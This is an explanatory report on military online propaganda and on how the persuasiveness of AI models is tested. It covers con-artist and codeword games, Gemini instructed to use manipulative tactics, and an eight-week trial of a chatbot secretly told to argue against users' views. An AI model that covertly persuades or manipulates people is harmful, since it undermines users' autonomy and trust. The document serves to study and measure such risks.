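The Pentagon ordered a review of its covert online work soon after the 2022 study *Unheard Voice* appeared. One worry, according to *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), was that fake accounts could damage American credibility even when their posts were true. DiResta, who co-wrote *Unheard Voice*, has since traced seven newer news sites to advertising by General Dynamics Information Technology, the original contractor for the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. These sites seem to spread their articles through paid advertisements rather than invented people.

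Posts from the sites' main accounts have had more than 67 million views on X. Over 56 million of those views were of 227 tweets from the Spanish-language account of *Entorno Diario*, a site critical of China's role in Latin America, an average of about 247,000 per tweet. Its English-language account posted similar material but averaged 18 views per tweet. The most likely explanation is that someone paid to promote the Spanish tweets and not the English ones.

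Those 67 million views mainly show how much advertising someone bought, though a contractor could present them as a triumph after the earlier campaigns averaged half a like per tweet. The replies are more informative because they seem to come from real people, and some were sceptical. DiResta found 24 users who had asked Grok, the AI assistant on X, to check *Entorno Diario*'s claims. In the exchanges DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the claims but never identified the American government as the funder. However, 24 users' requests provide almost no evidence of what everyone else who saw the tweets thought of them.

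Paid advertising makes a proper test easier because an advertiser can withhold its advertisements from a control group, as researchers did with the inoculation videos on YouTube. If the military has tested these sites this way, it has not published the results.

Sam Biddle of *The Intercept* discovered that one of the sites also used an AI-generated newsreader on Instagram. In August 2025 he had reported on a more ambitious plan, a list of technologies that Special Operations Command wanted from industry. It included AI agents that could write propaganda and respond to audiences in real time, and models of whole societies on which planners could test messages first. Testing on simulated audiences would be very cheap, but the simulations could share the weakness of Simulmatics's model of voters, in which reactions to a speech were only assumed.

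AI could also take over the scoring. The specialists who visited WebOps in 2014 concluded that computers would rate exchanges at least as accurately as analysts, and more cheaply. Better ratings would address the problem of 69 per cent agreement, but they would not supply the missing control group or remove a contractor's interest in the result.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) examined three sets of messages and found that Africa Command had measured their effectiveness as the department's guidance required. The government blacked out much of the report before releasing it in February 2026, so the public cannot see how well the messages worked. The department directs future funding to activities it considers effective. This is sensible if the measurements are sound, but it may give every command that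 assesses its own messages a reason to report success. A command that counted engagements could now raise its score at very little cost by using AI agents to send thousands of replies an hour.

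## How AI persuasiveness is tested

AI developers usually measure persuasion more directly than the contractor that scored WebOps did. Their tests tend to record what a listener thinks before and after hearing from a model, or what the listener then does. The tests differ in who listens and who judges the result. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes AI models as persuaders, as targets of persuasion, and as judges of the result. A test in which models play all three roles costs little and can cover fraud or dangerous lies without exposing people to them, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can persuade a person.

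### Tests with human readers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early test of the simplest design in April 2024. Esin Durmus and colleagues chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have fixed views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote opposing claims about each. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words by a person or a model, and rated the claim again. The researchers scored each argument by the change in rating. Newer versions of Claude tended to be more persuasive than older ones, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the newest, were about as persuasive as those written by people.

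People who answer the same question twice within minutes can guess what the researchers are looking for. The US Army's researchers had reduced this risk by disguising their second questionnaire. Durmus's team instead had some participants read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their answers. This check is weak, because someone who shifts their rating on space policy by a point to please the researchers will not do the same for the freezing point of water. A control group that rated the same claims twice and read something irrelevant in between would have been more informative.

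OpenAI's ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI's models wrote replies to old posts, and human evaluators scored these alongside replies from forum members. In 2024 the company reported that its o1 model outscored a human reply about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. But the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and the people who had posted the opinions never read the model's replies. O'Keefe's review found that such judgements are a poor guide to which message works better. The human replies also came from ordinary forum members, who are easier to beat than expert persuaders.

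Some tests use a live conversation, in which a person states an opinion, exchanges several messages with a model, and then states their opinion again. Salvi's debates with GPT-4 used this design. The model can respond to each person's actual objections, and Bozdag and colleagues cite research in which four turns of persuasion worked better than one. But researchers lose some control over the arguments participants receive. Hovland's team knew exactly how its two recorded talks about the Pacific war differed, whereas each participant in a chat receives a different argument, so it is hard to tell afterwards which part of it worked.

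### Simulated listeners and automatic judges

OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay use a second model in place of a human target. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) describes adapted versions of both tests. In its version of MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and the second model plays a target with an imaginary $100. They exchange messages for up to ten turns, and the score is the average number of dollars the target hands over. In its version of MakeMeSay, the tested model has 15 rounds to get its partner to say a secret codeword. The tested model wins if the partner says the word first and then cannot identify it when asked.

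Both games score what the listener does, which is an advantage over asking for opinions. But the simulated target in MakeMePay loses nothing by being generous. Simulated listeners can also be far too easy to persuade. In another test that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the simulated person agreed to almost every request until it was instructed to resist. The difficulty of such a test therefore depends heavily on a sentence or two in the researchers' instructions.

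Simulated listeners may also weigh evidence differently from people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without special instructions, large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating, which means changing a belief by as much as the evidence warrants. People often change theirs by less. One simple model of this is

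new belief = *χ* × old belief + (1 − *χ*) × belief the evidence warrants

where *χ* (chi) runs from 0 for a perfect Bayesian to 1 for someone who never budges. Suppose a juror starts at 50 per cent and the evidence warrants 80. With *χ* at 0.5, the juror moves only to 65. Others reason towards the conclusion they prefer. A persuader who relies on good evidence may therefore do better with a simulated juror than with a real one, and a persuader who plays on wishful thinking may do worse.

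An automatic judge is a model that rates how persuasive a text is, with no human listener. Durmus's team tried this in 2024 and found that the model's scores matched people's poorly. Dementaviciute and colleagues later found better agreement, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matching 77 per cent of 211 human verdicts on which of two texts was more persuasive. Even perfect agreement would leave the same weakness as ChangeMyView, because those people were also judging persuasiveness rather than being persuaded.

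### What the companies and the EU now assess

OpenAI used its persuasion tests to help decide whether a model was safe to release. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, each graded from low to critical. A model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. No documented persuader, including the Chinese prison authorities, has come near that level.

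The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. The company now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria but does not say which ones it fails. Persuasion seems most likely to fail the last two, because governments could already run propaganda campaigns in 2021 and a campaign usually does its damage gradually.

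OpenAI instead relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or manipulation, and on investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought the company might now be treating persuasion as a "higher-level societal and regulatory issue". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even moved to the framework's list of risks needing more research. Monitoring is reasonable because no test before release can show how many fake accounts someone will later run. But it detects activity, which, as with the WebOps engagement counts, is a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

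The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act, reintroduced the subject as "harmful manipulation". Providers of the most capable models commit to assessing it as one of the systemic risks. OpenAI therefore covers it in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines severe harm much more broadly, to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company describes three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

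Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a manipulation threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The announcement doesn't quantify "substantially". The company still called the threshold exploratory in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), and it kept manipulation among the misuse risks in version 3.1 of the framework that April.

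Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for persuasion. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation, although Anthropic did not list that risk when it first announced the framework.

These current rules all concern manipulation and leave out persuasion by honest argument, however effective. The distinction is defensible, but a company applying it has to examine how the model persuaded people as well as how many it persuaded.

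### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Participants answered a question on a scale of 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which was secretly instructed to win them over to one side. The researchers also told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts in the other half.

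Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and faced two choices. First, they could agree in principle to sign a petition about the policy or to talk to a financial or health adviser. Second, they could give part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their chosen investment, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed the money was at stake, but the researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told them so at the end.

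The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome. To strengthen their view, people had to start neutral or on the side being promoted and move at least halfway to the end of the scale. Only those who started on the other side could switch.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
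| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: gave money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: switched sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: strengthened view | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: switched sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

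Gemini changed opinions more than behaviour. In finance, it raised the share of people who switched sides by 27 to 30 percentage points and the share who staked their bonus by 8 to 10 points. In public policy, it produced about 5 to 7 more signatures per hundred people, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, it had no clear effect on either choice. There, it also strengthened fewer views than the cards did when it was not told to manipulate.

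The cards were also meant to persuade, so these differences show how much a conversation added to one-sided reading and understate Gemini's effect compared with no message at all. The three subjects are also hard to compare because the cards were not equally effective. The health cards, written as reviews from ordinary users, strengthened 58 per cent of views, while the finance cards, written as analysts' opinions, strengthened 17 per cent. Participants also rated Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

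Results differed between countries on every outcome, mostly between India and the other two. Indians were more likely to commit themselves or spend money on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. This is a good reason not to assume that American results apply in India. But the comparison combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read cards, so it doesn't show whether Indians were more or less open to AI persuasion in particular.

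### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues studied how Gemini persuaded people by checking its messages for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming an outside group. They distinguished propensity, how often a model uses such tactics, from efficacy, how far it succeeds in changing people. They measured propensity only in the policy conversations. When they told Gemini to manipulate, 30.3 per cent of its messages contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a goal.

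One version of Gemini sent more than three times as many manipulative messages as the other, but the outcomes were almost the same. With more manipulative messages, the share of people who switched sides rose from 46 to 49 per cent and the share who signed a petition rose from 39 to 40 per cent, differences that could easily be due to chance. Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is good evidence, at least on policy, that developers cannot use a count of manipulative messages to predict how many people a model will persuade.

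In the health conversations, instructing Gemini to manipulate raised the share of participants who switched sides from 41 to 55 per cent. Participants also rated this version of Gemini more knowledgeable, so the instruction may have worked by making it livelier. Without a count of the tactics used in these conversations, it is impossible to tell whether manipulation was responsible.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual tactics. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These results do not show that guilt backfires, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and Gemini may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

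Another AI model produced the counts. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent of the time on a set weighted towards borderline cases. On a small sample of those cases, the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between outside experts and the AI judge was 0.15, and agreement between the experts and ordinary people was slightly below zero. Such errors could not easily explain the gap between 8.8 and 30.3 per cent, but neither figure is precise. If people cannot agree on which messages are manipulative, a rule limiting their number will be hard to enforce.

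### Nine tests, fifteen models

Akbulut and colleagues studied one model in depth. Developers and regulators also want to know which of several models is the most persuasive, and they often use automated tests to find out. Dementaviciute and colleagues, at universities in Belgium, the Netherlands and Lithuania, checked whether these tests rank models the same way. They adapted nine published methods, ran them on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, played the listener in every test that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge.

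The last column of the table shows how closely each ranking followed the models' general ability, which the researchers measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. Random orderings would usually give values between −0.52 and 0.52.

| Test | The model's task | What is scored | Match with general ability |
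|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a social or political claim | Listener's change of opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | Judge's preference over a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk someone into eating less meat | Listener's change of intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
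| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword | Games won | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | Judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the listener out of money | Dollars handed over | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a falsehood | Listener's answers that repeat it | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer against two other models | Shift in the others' answers | Not calculated |

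The researchers checked each test for consistency before comparing the tests. They split each test's items in half and checked whether the two halves ranked the models alike. Eight tests passed, but Mislead Debate failed, largely because a limit on message length had cut off some models in mid-argument.

Among the eight consistent tests, the average rank correlation was about 0.25. For two rankings of *n* models, the rank correlation is

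*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Unrelated rankings give about 0. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's two places typically differ by about 5.3, compared with 6.1 if someone had shuffled the lists. Put another way, if one test rates model A above model B, a second test will agree roughly 58 per cent of the time, when a coin toss would agree 50 per cent of the time. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first.

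Random error in the scores explains little of this, since correcting for it raises the average only to 0.29. The choice of models matters more. With a different fifteen, the average could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Much of the agreement came from weak models, which most tests placed near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average was zero. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but company frameworks and the EU Code mainly address the most advanced models.

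Five of the eight tests mostly called for open argument, and their average correlation with one another was 0.56. The average was 0.03 among the three that required manipulation (MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and False Claim). However, the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically reliable after correcting for the number tried.

General ability accounts for part of the agreement between the rankings. Subjective Opinion ranked the models almost exactly as the ability tests did, so it may measure little besides general ability. When the researchers removed the influence of ability from all the rankings, the average correlation fell to 0.15. A single task is a narrow sample of persuasion, as was the single film in the Army's comparison of media.

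### When a refusal counts as a failure

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, ranked first on two of the tests and last on MakeMeSay, because it refused to play any of the 50 games. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. That score is a fair description of what a user would get from the released model, but it doesn't show whether the model could trick someone into saying a codeword.

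Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation between the tests from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from removing Claude Fable 5.1's single result on MakeMeSay. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time.

Some refusals are harder to spot. On the False Claim test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined openly, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood it was supposed to defend. When it did defend one, the simulated listener repeated the falsehood 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A model's score on such a test is roughly

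score = share of tasks it carries out × success rate when it does

GPT-5.6 Sol defended 36 per cent of the falsehoods and succeeded with 91 per cent of those, so it scores 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A weaker model that defended 88 per cent and succeeded with 63 per cent of those would score 0.55 and look much more dangerous. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

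The 91 per cent figure may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's persuasive ability, though. The model chose which falsehoods to defend, and it may have defended the more believable ones and corrected the absurd ones. To compare ability fairly, every model would have to defend the same claims.

An ordinary user who asks a model for help with a lie depends on its willingness to help. The model's ability to persuade matters more if a fraudster disguises the request or someone retrains the model to stop it refusing. Developers can measure ability separately from willingness by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI did with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still calls for tests on a version that rarely refuses, but only for the risks it tracks, which no longer include persuasion.

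Willingness to persuade when asked is also different from propensity, which is how often a model tries to persuade or manipulate without being asked. None of the nine tests measured propensity, because they all told the model to persuade someone. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that developers report refusals, including indirect ones, separately from success. They also recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question and stating what each task asked the model to do. These steps would take little work, because the information is already in the transcripts.

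### No agreed standard of persuasiveness

The comparison shows that the nine tests cannot all be measuring the same thing. It does not show which of them, if any, measures how well a model persuades people, because there is no accepted measure to check them against. Even if all nine had given matching results, those results could still have been wrong, particularly since most of the tests used the same simulated listener.

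That listener was a fairly small and inexpensive model. When the researchers replaced it with a Claude model on two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.77 and 0.83, so the choice of listener mattered somewhat. People could differ from both language models by much more. The researchers also changed the original methods to make them comparable, for example by shortening some replies and using only the harmless scenarios from one study. Their results therefore apply to the adapted versions, and the originals might agree better or worse.

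Researchers could supply part of the missing standard by having the same fifteen models discuss harmless subjects with several thousand volunteers, then checking which automated ranking came closest to the results. The study would be expensive, and new models would soon replace the ones tested. It would also leave the manipulative tests mostly unchecked, because researchers cannot ethically let a model cheat volunteers out of their savings to check MakeMePay's results. Akbulut and colleagues came as close as they thought acceptable, using invented charities and a three-dollar bonus.

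## Why survey experiments show larger effects than everyday use

Nearly every human test of AI persuasion recruits people who have agreed to read a message or hold a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and point out that such studies do not address whether people regard AI outreach as legitimate. Carl Hovland, whose wartime audiences could not leave, addressed a similar problem in a 1959 article, *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change*. Experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience, while surveys of people living through real campaigns found far less change. In Ohio in 1940, for example, Lazarsfeld's team estimated that the presidential campaign had changed the political position of about 5 per cent of voters.

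Hovland attributed much of the difference to exposure. In an experiment, everyone receives the message, including people who would never have chosen it. Outside the laboratory, people tend to choose messages they already agree with, so much of a campaign's output reaches voters who already support it.

Experimenters also chose topics on which a single message might change someone's mind, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Survey researchers studied people's votes and other choices tied to their families, habits and loyalties. Experimenters usually asked for opinions within minutes of the message, while a survey might come weeks or months later. Hovland also noted some smaller differences. Students may assume that their teacher endorses whatever he reads out in class, and someone who hears a message at home can discuss it with friends who share his old opinion.

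He concluded that the two kinds of study did not contradict each other, because they described different situations. That is sensible, but the studies he compared differed in all these ways at once, so he could not say how much each difference contributed to the gap. Publication bias may also have widened it.

### Small effects on votes

Later researchers avoided one weakness of the surveys by running randomized experiments in real campaigns. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of these experiments, including nine of their own. Campaigns and other groups had contacted voters by mail, by telephone or at the door. The best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

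The exceptions fit Hovland's account fairly well. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the change faded before election day. Effects also appeared in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party.

For *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements to about 34,000 Americans in 59 online survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points, though the second effect could be due to chance. The participants were a captive audience and answered questions immediately, so these two conditions do not guarantee a large effect, at least when the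 message is short and most people already have firm views of the candidates.

AI conversations also seem to move people less on candidates than on policies. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in which more than 42,000 British participants discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their views moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and Rand told Scientific American that their preferences moved by "a couple of percentage points". He thought this was substantially more than a campaign advertisement would achieve. The two studies used different models in different countries, so the comparison is rough.

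### AI against expert persuaders

A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven early studies comparing AI with people and found no significant difference in persuasiveness, though results varied widely between studies. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that most of this variation came from differences in the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

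Newer models have been more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations, which they ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged typed messages with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about an unrelated topic.

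The researchers looked for skilled human opponents for the AI. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited back about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research each, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They then gave 43 of these debaters a coaching tool that showed them how the AI had been instructed and what it would have written in their place. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved people, in points on a 100-point scale.

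| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length (a difference of 0.0 points, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With them, its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two studies, those that made more claims persuaded more. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which is worrying because participants were bad at telling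 when a partner had made something up.

The constraint changed speed and length together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Typing also seems to have held the human experts back. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150, and canvassers mostly work by talking. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to speech, and that disabling copy and paste may have slowed people who would normally use prepared answers.

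Hovland's point about timing applies strongly here. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. Someone who measured opinions only then would have reported that a conversation with one of the best persuaders available makes hardly any difference.

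The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a typed conversation with an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the difference of about 15p is well established.

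This donation result is evidence against the suspicion that AI changes only people's questionnaire answers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The researchers had also given participants the money minutes earlier. When they offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they did not detect more giving among those who had talked to the AI than among the others.

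### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In all four experiments, the researchers arranged for someone to receive the persuasive message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla is the political scientist who, with Broockman, had pooled the campaign experiments.

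The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, voice and image features, using the existing models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

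For the 1,422 people in the covert group, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but their final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. In the other two groups, the final survey included a chat about autumn instead.

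| Result | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% range | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments, which may have had no effect at all. Velez and colleagues report a statistically significant effect on their preregistered one-sided test, but the range in the table extends down to zero, and none of seven weekly surveys during the study detected an effect. The upper end of the range makes an average effect much above 0.07 SD unlikely for a covert campaign of this kind.

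### How much of the gap is missed exposure

Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. The researchers had picked basic income because it touches on jobs, money and automation, but after five weeks it had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

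The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over the whole covert group. If the instruction had no effect on people whose conversations never touched on basic income, then

0.034 = 0.60 × effect on those who met the topic + 0.40 × 0

and the effect on those who met the topic is 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. The assumption is reasonable, because the chatbot was otherwise the same as the control group's. Velez and colleagues made a stricter version of the calculation. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and subtracted the share of the other groups who had met such an argument by chance. Being in the covert group raised exposure by 51 percentage points on this count, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD.

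Either figure is still less than a fifth of 0.36. If missed exposure were the whole explanation, the covert group should have moved by about 0.60 × 0.36, or 0.22 SD, but it moved by less than a sixth of that. The people who encountered the topic were not a random sample, since they talked more about money and work, but they would have to be extremely hard to persuade to explain the rest of the gap.

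The covert arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. But people who encountered the topic did so in three or four conversations on average, so they saw roughly 200 words about it over the eight weeks. This figure is rough because it multiplies the average number of conversations by the median word count, and the open conversation may have contained more arguments that did not mention basic income by name. Even so, the amount of text does not seem to be the main reason for the gap in effects. A passing remark while someone is planning a budget probably persuades less than the same words in a discussion of the policy, where the user has to reply to them.

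Some of the gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before that survey. Adjusted for missed exposure, the covert effect among them was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole group. Among people with an opening in the last seven days, it was 0.087 SD. These comparisons are not randomized, but Hovland would have expected the larger effect after more recent conversations.

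An earlier trial on the same platform suggests how fast such effects fade. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and instructed it to present social media favourably to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 SD and were still 0.10 SD higher three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.22 SD after three weeks, still well above the covert effect. Nobody knows whether it did, because the researchers cancelled a planned second survey when the first showed little effect from the covert arguments.

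Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who received a larger number of covert arguments changed their views more. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of the group with the highest predictions later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that extra conversations had no effect. If every conversation had added the same small amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the study was too small to detect that reliably.

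### What the experiment leaves open

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion look more effective than it would be in ordinary use. The subject was basic income, on which few Americans have firm views. The researchers paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, and changed the platform to bring the economy up more often. They estimate that reaching the same share of people without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Other subjects offer far fewer chances to persuade. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and the war in Iran in 0.7 per cent.

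Other features of the study may have reduced the effect. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers had not trained the models for persuasion. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive information. Fewer than one in a thousand emailed voters enrolled, and participants were more politically engaged than voters in general.

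A company whose chatbot argued harder might have more effect, but users might notice. Velez and colleagues found that users saw even this cautious chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one (by 0.12 SD) and were slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They infer that covert persuasion carries a commercial cost. The evidence for this is thin, because both differences were only just statistically significant and the covert group used the chatbot about as much as the control group did during the eight weeks.

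The tenfold gap also reflects more than the difference between a survey and everyday life, because the open conversation was longer, more direct and more recent than the covert remarks. Its size depends on the audience too. In a trial before the launch, an open conversation about basic income moved people from an online panel by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other, roughly twice as far as it later moved the voters. A fuller comparison would include a fourth group whose chatbot openly invited them to discuss basic income during ordinary use and let them decline, as most of them might well have done.

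### Texts and telephone calls

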